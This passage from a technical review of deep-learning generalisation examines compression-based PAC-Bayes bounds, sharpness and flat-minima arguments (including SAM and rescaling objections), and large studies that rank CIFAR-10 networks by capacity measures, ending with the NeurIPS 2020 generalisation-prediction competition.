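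Göring and colleagues also suggest why bounds based on noisy weights tend to be loose. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%, but nearest-neighbour classification on the last hidden layer of the same noisy network still reached 84%. Noise apparently damages the final layer more than the representation below it.

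### Compression as an explanation

Only bounds that use neither held-out images nor a trained prior could explain generalisation. Lotfi and colleagues argue that compression alone can explain many facts about generalisation, and their experiments support several of their claims.

In one experiment with a convolutional and a fully connected network of 500,000 weights each, the convolutional network compressed better on CIFAR-10 and had the lower bound. Shuffling the pixels of the images reversed both results. The bounds agree with how the networks generalise, since convolution helps only when neighbouring pixels are related.

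With shuffled labels, every bound rose to 100%. Random labels require 166,000 bits (20 KiB), while the compressed CIFAR-10 network trained on the true labels takes up 1.2 KiB, so compressed size passes the randomisation test.

Bounds from this method also suggest that the randomness of SGD is not essential. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a bound of 74.7% when trained with SGD and 75.3% when trained on all the images at every step.

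These ResNet-18 bounds are far higher than the 58.2% bound for the small convolutional network, although ResNet-18 is normally the more accurate classifier. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller networks, even though larger ones tend to generalise better. A measure with this bias would rank networks of different sizes in the wrong order.

### Training error in the compressed network

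In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) question whether the compression bounds are tight for the right reason. They split the bound of Lotfi and colleagues into its two parts and varied the number of training images. They also tested many other measures.

The compressed network had a large training error, which rose towards its test error as the training set grew. Zhang and Louis conclude that this error makes up most of the bound, and that the bound may therefore measure the quality of the compression more than the generalisation of the original network.

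Solving Catoni's version of the PAC-Bayes bound for the training error gives about 32% for the 1.2 KiB compressed CIFAR-10 network, whose bound is 58.2%. Only the other 26 points are a penalty for complexity. For the 46.3 KiB ImageNet network, whose bound is 94.1%, the training error is about 74% and the penalty is 20 points. By comparison, ordinary networks fit every CIFAR-10 training image, and even a ResNet-18 has a test error of only about 30% on ImageNet.

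Zhang and Louis also found that the KL divergence stayed almost flat as the training set grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They take this to mean that the complexity term misses how the difficulty of learning changes with the amount of data. This criticism is less convincing, because they held the subspace dimension fixed, at 3,500 or 10,000 for CIFAR-10, and the size of the compressed network is roughly that dimension times a few bits. Most of the flatness could therefore come from their setup, whereas Lotfi and colleagues choose the dimension separately for each problem. A flat term is also not necessarily wrong, because the rule that separates cats from trucks does not get more complicated with more photographs.

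The large training error is the more serious problem, because the puzzle concerns networks that fit their training images perfectly. A guarantee for the compressed network does not automatically extend to the original, but the stand-in argument would extend it by adding the share of images on which the two networks disagree. A ResNet with a test error of 5% and a compressed network with an error of at least 32% must disagree on at least 27% of images. Adding this to 58.2% gives at least 85%, close to the 90% error of random guessing.

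### Simple networks and simple classes

Compression bounds give better guarantees for simpler networks, so the objection that Sterkenburg and colleagues raise against explanations based on simplicity also applies to these bounds. They argue that simplicity depends on the language of description, and they know of no theorem that connects it to generalisation. For any given network, someone could design a code that describes it in a single bit.

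The PAC-Bayes bound penalises each network according to the length of its description, and it holds for every distribution of images. The length depends on the language used to describe the network, but the bound is valid as long as that language is fixed before anyone sees the training data. This rules out choosing a code after training that describes the resulting network in one bit.

But the bound works by counting the networks in a class. Fewer than 2^9,831 networks have descriptions of at most 9,830 bits, which is 1.2 KiB. Applied to all of them, the plain finite-class bound gives a penalty of √(9,831 · log 2 / 100,000), or 26 points, the same as for the compressed CIFAR-10 network. A short description matters because few networks can have one. A class of equally many networks with long, complicated descriptions would get the same guarantee. On this point the mathematics supports Sterkenburg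 and colleagues.

According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a learning method with a complex hypothesis class gets a classical guarantee if it trades some fit to the training data for simplicity. A network compressed to 1.2 KiB with a 32% training error makes this trade.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the compression bounds are non-vacuous, but note that they are tight only if networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the problem. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this compressibility to the large amount of structure in real datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard that as an assumption that still needs a justification.

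Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best value any posterior can reach depends only on the distribution of training error among networks drawn from the prior. For Catoni's bound in its simplest form to guarantee a 1.5% error from 60,000 images, the prior must give a weight of at least 5.3 × 10^−12 to networks with a training error of 1.65% or less. That weight is tiny, but a classifier that guesses every MNIST label at random has a chance below 10^−50,000 of reaching such a low error.

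They therefore credit the success of Lotfi and colleagues to the preference for compressible networks rather than to PAC-Bayes theory. This seems fair. The theorem turns a network's short description into a guarantee about its generalisation, and the experiments show that some networks with short descriptions classify photographs much better than chance. Neither explains why ordinary training, which puts no limit on description length, finds networks that do far better than these compressible ones.

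## Sharpness of the loss around a trained network

A PAC-Bayes bound for noisy weights is tight only if the network still classifies its training images well after noise is added to its weights. Sharpness is the rise in training loss when the trained weights move slightly. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly in every direction and sharp if it rises quickly in some direction. Many researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima have small generalisation gaps.

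### Worst-case and average sharpness

Let L(w) be the training loss at the weights w, and let ε be a small change to those weights. The two usual definitions are

worst-case sharpness = maximum of L(w + ε) − L(w) over all ε of length at most ρ

average sharpness = average of L(w + ε) − L(w) over Gaussian noise ε with spread σ

At a minimum of the loss, worst-case and average sharpness under small weight changes depend only on the Hessian. Worst-case sharpness is about ρ²/2 times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Average sharpness is about σ²/2 times the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

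The two definitions can rank networks differently. Suppose the Hessian of network A has one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0, while that of network B has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case sharpness is 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B, but with σ = 0.01, the average sharpness is 0.005 for A and 0.05 for B.

### Sharpness in a PAC-Bayes bound

In the bounds with Gaussian noise on the weights, the average training error of the noisy networks equals the training error of the trained network plus its average sharpness, measured in error instead of loss. With starting weights w₀ and n training images, the bound becomes

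average true error ≤ training error + average sharpness + √( (‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + log(2n/δ)) / (2n − 1) )

In the earlier example with 60,000 images, doubling the noise cut the last term by about 20 points, so doubling it tightens the bound only if average sharpness rises by less than that.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) found that sharpness alone is not an adequate measure of capacity. Such a measure should be higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true labels. Sharpness was higher for random labels among large networks, but lower among small ones. The paper recommends combining sharpness with a norm of the weights.

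### Large batches and sharp minima

Much of the interest in sharpness began with Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. At each step, SGD and its variants estimate the direction of improvement from a batch of images. Keskar and colleagues trained the same networks with batches of 256 images and with batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10), until the loss stopped improving. They let each weight wᵢ change by at most 0.001 · (|wᵢ| + 1), searched for the highest training loss in that region, and reported

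sharpness = 100 · (highest loss − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy, small batches (%) | Test accuracy, large batches (%) | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.2 | 205 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shallow convolutional | 80.04 | 77.26 | 29 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep convolutional | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.7 | 925 |
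| CIFAR-100 | Shallow convolutional | 49.58 | 46.45 | 30 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep convolutional | 63.08 | 57.81 | 13 | 422 |

All these networks reached at least 99% training accuracy, so the lower test accuracy almost entirely reflects a larger generalisation gap. In every row, the sharper network has the larger gap.

Sharpness predicts test accuracy less well between rows. The deep CIFAR-10 network trained with large batches is 32 times as sharp as the shallow one trained with small batches, but its test accuracy is 7 points higher. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of 167, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

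Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small-batch gradient estimates pushes the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss. As evidence, they started large-batch training from weights reached by small-batch training. After enough small-batch epochs, the large-batch runs also ended at flat minima with good test accuracy.

Their own test of data augmentation counts against the link between sharp minima and poor generalisation. With augmented images, large batches matched or beat small ones on both deep networks, reaching 90.3% accuracy against 89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 65.9% against 63.1% on CIFAR-100. The large-batch minima were still sharper than the small-batch ones, with sharpness values of 469 and 271.

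*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) offers another explanation for why networks trained with large batches generalise worse, which is that their weights are updated fewer times. One pass through CIFAR-10 gives about 195 updates with batches of 256 images and 10 with batches of 5,000. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adapting the number of updates can remove the large-batch penalty completely, and another group lost no accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images.

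Regularisation also breaks the link between sharpness and the generalisation gap. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue of DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, this eigenvalue grew with batch size, as Keskar and colleagues would expect. But regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than unregularised ones, and they generalised better.

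### Rescaling the layers

A more basic objection is that sharpness can change while the network's predictions stay the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, start from a property of the ReLU: for any positive α, max(αz, 0) = α · max(z, 0). In a network with two layers of weights,

f(x) = W₂ · max(W₁x, 0)

multiplying W₁ by α and dividing W₂ by α leaves every output unchanged. Training error, test error and the generalisation gap therefore stay the same too. The Hessian does not. Its entries for W₁ shrink by a factor of α², and its entries for W₂ grow by α².

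The smallest example has one hidden unit and two weights, f(x) = b · max(ax, 0), with a single training example x = 1 whose target is 1. For positive weights, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1, and all networks with ab = 1 compute the same function.

| Weights (a, b) | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Worst-case sharpness with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 0.50 |
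| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 50 |

At a = α and b = 1/α, the largest eigenvalue is α² + 1/α², which has no upper limit. Worst-case sharpness increases greatly because a change of 0.1 is a tenth of the weight b in the first network and ten times b in the third.

Dinh and colleagues prove the same for larger networks. In deep networks, rescaling can make most of the non-zero eigenvalues arbitrarily large, so counting the steep directions does not help. Defining flatness as the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant does not help either, because rescaling extends that region without limit and every minimum has infinite volume.

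The argument proves that sharp networks with small gaps exist. Ordinary training probably does not produce layers with such unequal scales, so sharpness could still be informative about the networks people train. In the example above, rescaling also cannot reduce the eigenvalue below 2, so it remains possible that all flat networks generalise well.

Weight normalisation stores each weight vector as a length and a separate direction vector, whose size has no effect on the output. Shrinking the direction vector therefore makes the loss sharper without changing any prediction, and enlarging it makes the loss flatter. Batch normalisation has a similar effect, and Zhang and Louis prove that a learning-rate schedule can inflate the weights of a batch-normalised network during training while its predictions stay the same.

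### Sharpness relative to the size of the weights

One response is to measure each weight's change relative to the weight's size. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss over all weight changes ε for which the vector of ratios εᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ. In the two-weight example, the allowed changes turn a into a(1 + s) and b into b(1 + t), with s² + t² ≤ ρ². The new product is ab(1 + s)(1 + t). Since ab = 1 in all three networks, they have the same adaptive sharpness, 0.011.

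Kwon and colleagues tested ordinary and adaptive sharpness on networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. Kendall's τ between sharpness and the generalisation gap was 0.174 for the ordinary version and 0.636 for the adaptive one. τ improved most among networks that differed only in weight decay, from −0.297 to 0.534. Stronger weight decay shrinks the weights, so changing them by a fixed amount probably raises the loss more, even though the network generalises better. Among networks that differed only in dropout, τ was close to zero for both versions.

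### Training for flatness

A correlation does not show that sharpness affects the gap. Training networks to be flat is a more direct test, and Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the standard method for it, known as SAM. Their starting point is a bound that holds with high probability under some technical conditions:

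true loss ≤ (highest training loss within distance ρ of w) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where h is an increasing function. SAM minimises the first term, and ordinary weight decay stands in for the second. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in that direction, to w + ρ · g/‖g‖. This is approximately the worst point nearby.
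3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

A SAM step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step, so Foret and colleagues allowed the ordinary CIFAR runs up to twice as many epochs. The ImageNet rows show each method's best result from three training lengths.

| Dataset | Network | Test error without SAM (%) | Test error with SAM (%) |
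|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, basic augmentation | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, learned augmentation | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet, basic augmentation | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, learned augmentation | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 20.9 | 19.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

SAM also reduced sharpness. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

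SAM's gains are real, but lower sharpness may not be the cause, because SAM changes the whole course of training. For example, it makes networks fit their training images less closely. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SAM improved Mixer-B/16's performance on test images while raising its training loss. When Foret and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with 80% noisy labels, it reached 26.2% test accuracy with SGD and 77.9% with SAM, presumably because SAM kept it from memorising many of the wrong labels.

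SAM also works better when it departs from the theory behind it. The bound is about a single change to the weights that raises the loss on the whole training set, but in practice SAM computes a separate change for each small group of m images. In a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, smaller groups tended to give lower test error. Foret and colleagues also found that a more exact gradient of their objective surprisingly gave worse results.

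Sharpness computed on small groups of examples has also been found to predict the generalisation gap better, so it may be a better version of the measure. The results of Kwon and colleagues are harder to explain this way. They compared two versions of adaptive sharpness, one that limits the length of the vector of relative weight changes and one that limits its largest entry. Limiting the largest entry gave a higher rank correlation with the gap, averaged over the four hyperparameters (0.626 against 0.429), but limiting the length worked better as a training objective.

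### Flat networks that do not generalise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest networks always generalise. Each input is a string of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the first two. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and train four kinds of two-layer ReLU network with a version of SAM that uses one example per step.

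| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds on the hidden units | yes | yes |
| Thresholds | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

The second row has a short explanation. A hidden unit with a threshold can respond to a single training example and to no other, so a network with one unit per example can memorise the whole training set. This network is also as flat as any exact fit can be:

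1. When the network fits every example exactly, the trace is proportional to the sum over examples of ‖∇f(x)‖², the squared length of the gradient of the output.
2. A unit with output h and outgoing weight v that is active on an example adds h² + v²(d + 1) to this quantity. That is at least 2√(d + 1) · |hv|.
3. The products hv must add up to the label, which is +1 or −1. Every exact fit therefore has ‖∇f(x)‖² of at least 2√(d + 1) on every example.
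4. The memorising network reaches this minimum, since each of its units serves one example and can balance h against v freely.

The memorising network gets only its n training strings right, so its error over all 2^d strings of length d is 1 − n/2^d, which is almost 100% for 100 training strings of length 30. Wen and colleagues prove that another network with thresholds is just as flat, as measured by the trace, and makes no errors.

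Without thresholds, flatness does help. The proof shows that low sharpness then forces a norm of the weights to be small, which limits Rademacher complexity. The fourth row is the clearest case in which something other than low sharpness must have guided SAM, because some of the flattest networks there generalise badly, yet SAM found one that generalises well. These results come from tiny networks on an artificial task, and they show only that flatness does not always ensure good generalisation.

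### Sharpness of trained ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether sharpness predicts generalisation in networks used in practice. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. To make the test fair, they compared only networks with the same architecture and training images.

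They mainly used adaptive sharpness, which can still depend on the scale of a network's scores. Doubling all the scores of a network that fits its training images lowers its loss and can change its sharpness without changing any prediction. They therefore also computed sharpness after dividing each image's scores by their standard deviation, a step they call logit normalisation.

The table gives Kendall's τ between adaptive sharpness and test error for five groups of networks. A positive value means that sharper networks tend to have higher test error. Each cell shows the range of τ over the radii tested. The version of sharpness used here either limits the largest relative change of any weight or uses the corresponding noise.

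| Networks | Worst-case, normalised | Worst-case, not normalised | Average, normalised | Average, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
| ViTs pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| 72 CLIP ViT-B/32 networks, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
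| ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 | −0.04 to 0.30 | −0.36 to 0.26 | −0.46 to 0.18 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
| Small ViTs on CIFAR-10 | −0.39 to −0.20 | −0.68 to −0.18 | −0.40 to −0.11 | −0.46 to −0.41 |

Most of the τ values are near zero or negative. The clear exception is normalised average sharpness on the first group, with τ above 0.4, but the same definition gives negative values for the pre-trained ViTs. The 56 networks in the first group had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there was plenty of variation to predict. Normalised worst-case sharpness mostly separated networks trained with dropout or a similar technique from the rest, which did not match the split in test error.

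ImageNet networks often do not fit all their training images, which might make sharpness harder to interpret. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 ViTs on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error, where test error and the generalisation gap are almost the same. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, sharper networks had clearly higher test error. The relationship disappeared when they pooled networks with different settings, because augmentation changes the gap without a matching change in sharpness, as in the large-batch experiments. For the ViTs, they found no strong positive correlation even among networks with the same augmentation settings.

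Adaptive sharpness did not improve on ordinary sharpness in the experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues. For the ResNets, ordinary sharpness had a weak positive τ of 0.14 to 0.30 at every radius, while τ for adaptive sharpness without normalisation was mostly negative. This seems to contradict Kwon and colleagues, but they varied weight decay, and ordinary sharpness did worst there. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead varied the learning rate, augmentation, mixup and the radius of SAM.

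On CIFAR-10, sharpness tracked the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter networks. High rates often improve generalisation in ResNets trained from scratch, so flatness looks beneficial there. But when a network such as CLIP has already learned good features from a much larger dataset, high rates during fine-tuning damage those features. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, two test sets of unusual or difficult images, the flatter fine-tuned CLIP networks tended to do worse, with τ as low as −0.58 for worst-case sharpness.

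Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a small model in which the right definition of sharpness depends on the data. The model is a linear predictor whose coefficients βᵢ are products uᵢvᵢ of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the weights, average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The sum is a good guide to test error if only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is a better one if they all matter about equally. Choosing between the two sharpness measures therefore requires knowing which case applies, and nobody knows this for photographs and vision transformers.

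### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have looked for better definitions of sharpness and for reasons why flatness sometimes predicts generalisation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new definition and reports a strong correlation with generalisation. Kwon and colleagues also reported a strong correlation, but it did not hold across the wider range of networks that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested.

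*The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) used sharpness to choose when to stop training. For a ResNet-20 trained on CINIC, a larger dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR images was 55.4% at the epoch with the smallest top Hessian eigenvalue and 56.9% at a much earlier epoch chosen by another Hessian-based criterion. For a ViT, the difference in accuracy was only 0.4 points.

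Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, examined the volume hypothesis, which holds that training finds flat minima because they take up more of the space of possible weights. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST and compared them on the loss computed from the 1% sample. All three were minima of that loss, including the one trained on all the data, which generalises best. Training on the 1% sample never found the better networks, because their minima had much smaller volumes on that loss. With more data, these minima became large relative to the others. On the small sample, the better classifiers had sharper minima, and flatter minima were the ones training was more likely to find.

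*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) revisits the PAC-Bayes idea that sharpness must be combined with a complexity measure to explain generalisation. It tests many pairs of sharpness and complexity measures on the original datasets instead of comparing true with random labels. Earlier attempts combined the two into one number with a fixed formula. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, such combinations reached rank correlations of only 0.360 and 0.398.

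## Ranking thousands of CIFAR-10 networks by capacity measure

The conflicting results of Kwon and colleagues and of Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that whether sharpness tracks the generalisation gap depends on which networks researchers compare. Larger studies try to reduce this dependence by training networks that differ in many settings and computing many measures on each one.

### Margins inside the network

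*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) was an early study of this kind. It covers 216 nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, in addition to ResNets. The 216 networks differ in width, dropout, weight decay, batch normalisation and augmentation, and their generalisation gaps range from 1 to 35 percentage points.

The spectral margin bound uses margins only at the network's output. This study also estimated how far the signals inside a layer would have to move before the network changed its answer:

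distance ≈ (score of the correct class − highest other score) / (steepness of that difference)

The steepness is the length of the gradient with respect to the layer's signals. If the correct class leads by 2 and the lead shrinks by 4 per unit of movement, the distance is about 0.5. The experimenters divided each distance by the spread of the layer's signals so that rescaling the weights between layers would not change it. They did this at the input and at three hidden layers, and summarised the distances at each of these four places with five numbers, including the median and quartiles. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the generalisation gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

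The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation in the gap that the formula accounts for, with a deduction for the number of inputs.

| Inputs to the formula | Nine-layer networks | ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 numbers | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| All 20 numbers, not divided by the spread | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Five numbers from the best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Five numbers from the spectrally normalised output margins of Bartlett and colleagues | 0.73 | – |

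Margins from several layers clearly predict the gap better than output margins do. But the formula is not a capacity measure in the strict sense, because fitting its coefficients requires networks whose test errors are already known. The formula still had an R² of 0.90 for the nine-layer networks and 0.81 for the ResNets when it was fitted on nine tenths of the networks and tested on the rest. That test is fairly easy, because the experimenters trained every configuration two or three times, so a held-out network probably had the same configuration as one used for fitting.

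The networks also differed in how well they fitted their training images. The experimenters used strong weight decay to get small gaps, and this lowered training accuracy. They also trained some networks with 20% of the labels wrong. The formula may partly measure these differences. Networks within a family all had the same depth.

### 2,187 networks with the same training loss

Jiang and colleagues designed their 2019 study to avoid these problems. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a network for every combination, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. All are convolutional, with two, four or eight blocks of layers. They then computed about 40 measures on each network, without fitting any measure's coefficients to known gaps.

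Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training images reached 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct class. They discarded the networks that never reached this loss, fewer than 5% of the total. If all networks had trained for the same number of epochs, those that learn faster would have fitted the images more closely, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the gap. Any measure that depends on the training loss would then have looked better than it is. They preferred cross-entropy to training error because training error is noisier and cannot distinguish between networks once it reaches zero.

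The losses did not match exactly, because they were estimated from 100 random batches. These small differences still had a Kendall's τ of 0.149 with the generalisation gap.

They left out data augmentation for a related reason. Networks trained with it often could not reach the target loss, and they consistently generalised better than the others, so training loss would have revealed which networks had used it. The study therefore does not cover the regulariser that had the largest effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

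Every network used batch normalisation, which can make sharpness meaningless. Jiang and colleagues therefore merged the normalisation into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure. They also ran the experiment five times and repeated it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training more than 10,000 networks in total.

### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

A measure can have a high τ just because it tracks depth. Deeper networks tended to have smaller gaps in this study. A measure that ranks networks by depth, and orders networks of equal depth at random, therefore has a τ of 0.362, even though it does not depend on the other six hyperparameters. About two thirds of all pairs differ in depth, so this τ means that the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 77% of those pairs.

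Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced a second coefficient, Ψ:

1. Pick one hyperparameter, such as dropout, and sort the networks into groups of three that differ only in that hyperparameter. There are 3⁶ = 729 such groups.
2. Compute τ within each group and average over the groups. The result is ψ for that hyperparameter.
3. Repeat this for each hyperparameter. Ψ is the average of the seven values of ψ.

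The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11. Its ψ is high for depth and about zero for the other six hyperparameters, so Ψ, the average of all seven, cannot be much more than 1/7, or 0.14.

The conditional mutual information test addresses the same problem differently. For two networks picked at random, mutual information quantifies how much knowing which one has the higher value of a measure helps in guessing which one has the larger gap. After scaling, it is 0 if the knowledge is useless and 1 if it determines the answer. A measure that puts 75% of pairs in the right order scores about 0.19, and so does one that puts 75% in the wrong order, because it is equally informative to anyone who knows that it is reversed.

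Jiang and colleagues computed this score with the values of up to two hyperparameters known, such as depth and learning rate, so that a measure could not score well just by reflecting those values. They did this for every such choice of hyperparameters and kept the lowest score. A measure that only reflects depth therefore scores about zero.

### Results for the main measures

The table shows τ over all CIFAR-10 networks, Ψ, and ψ for depth and dropout. Gradient noise is the variation between gradients computed on different batches at the end of training. Magnitude-aware sharpness is the inverse of the largest change to the weights, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at or below 10%. The benchmark in the last row ranks networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or two percentage points.

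| Measure | τ | Ψ | ψ for depth | ψ for dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0.000 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Gradient noise | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
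| True gap with noise (oracle) | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.657 |

The negative signs for parameter count mean that larger networks had smaller gaps, as in the width experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues. Almost all the effect comes from depth, since ψ for width is only −0.171.

The spectral bound has a negative ψ for all seven hyperparameters. Its link with depth comes mostly from the product of spectral norms, which gains a factor with every layer. Jiang and colleagues also tested the product on its own, and a variant they call the sum of spectral norms. The two have the same ψ for every hyperparameter except depth, where it is −0.909 for the product and +0.909 for the sum. That difference raises τ from −0.559 to 0.102, so how well a norm seems to predict generalisation can depend largely on how its formula handles depth.

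The problem with dropout is harder to fix by changing a formula. More dropout nearly always reduced the gap, but it also increased the norms, which in theory means more capacity. Jiang and colleagues suspect that dropout is at least partly responsible for the larger norms. One likely reason is training time. When only dropout changed, the networks that needed more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 usually had the smaller gap (ψ = −0.861), and longer training tends to move the weights further from their starting point. The results for distance from initialisation contradict theories in which networks that stay close to their starting weights generalise better. These results stayed negative among networks trained without weight decay.

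The path norm has a positive ψ for every hyperparameter, but most of its success also comes from depth. That success may not carry over to other architectures. In the ImageNet ResNets that Gonon and colleagues measured, the path norm grew enormously with depth while test accuracy improved.

Magnitude-aware sharpness was the best measure. Its ψ is positive for every hyperparameter, and its Ψ is slightly higher than the noisy oracle's, although its τ is much lower. The oracle is weaker than its name suggests, because its noise of two percentage points is what one would get by testing a network with a 20% error rate on only 400 held-out images.

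This sharpness measure no longer predicted the gap once it was turned into a proper PAC-Bayes bound. The bound adds a term for the size of the weights, and τ fell to −0.158, or to −0.225 when the term used the distance from the starting weights. Sharpness is therefore the part of the bound that predicts the gap, and the norm term makes the prediction worse.

The information scores separate the measures that depend on depth from those that do not:

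| Measure | No hyperparameter known | Depth known | Lowest score with two known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Spectral bound | 0.219 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Path norm | 0.103 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.174 | 0.142 | 0.054 |
| True gap with noise of two points | 0.413 | 0.361 | 0.164 |

Once depth is known, the spectral bound and the path norm lose about two thirds of their information, while sharpness loses less than a fifth. The spectral bound still scores higher than the path norm in every column because the test does not account for the direction of the correlation. Even the best measure's score of 0.054 is modest, equivalent to putting about 64% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%.

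The results on SVHN were similar. Magnitude-aware sharpness had a τ of 0.568 and a Ψ of 0.517, while the spectral bound had −0.616 and −0.329.

### The 2020 competition

Many of the same researchers then organised a public competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Under the rules in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which was meant to be higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The code had no access to the optimiser or dropout setting used to train the network.

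The networks were divided into eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 without a task 3. Networks in the same task share a dataset and type of architecture but differ in hyperparameters such as depth, batch size and weight decay. Nearly all of them fit their training images. Entrants could download tasks 1 and 2, and tasks 4 and 5 determined a public leaderboard. Only tasks 6 to 9, which entrants had not seen, decided the winner, and each team had one attempt at them. The score for a task was the lowest conditional mutual information, which entrants usually report multiplied by 100. On that scale, magnitude-aware sharpness scored 5.4 in the 2019 study.

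PGDL, the competition's website, lists reports on a wide range of ideas, including resistance to noise, graphs of the relations between images inside the network, and fractal dimension. The winners describe their entry in Natekar and Sharma (2020), *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. It multiplies two quantities:

- **Cluster separation.** The Davies-Bouldin index treats the images of each class as a cluster inside one layer of the network. For two classes, it adds the spreads of the clusters and divides by the distance between their centres. The average over pairs of classes is low when the classes form tight, well-separated clusters.
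- **Mixed-up inputs.** Blend two training images of the same class half and half, and count how often the network gives the blend a different class. A network that has memorised a mislabelled cat as a dog will probably misclassify a blend of that cat with a real dog.

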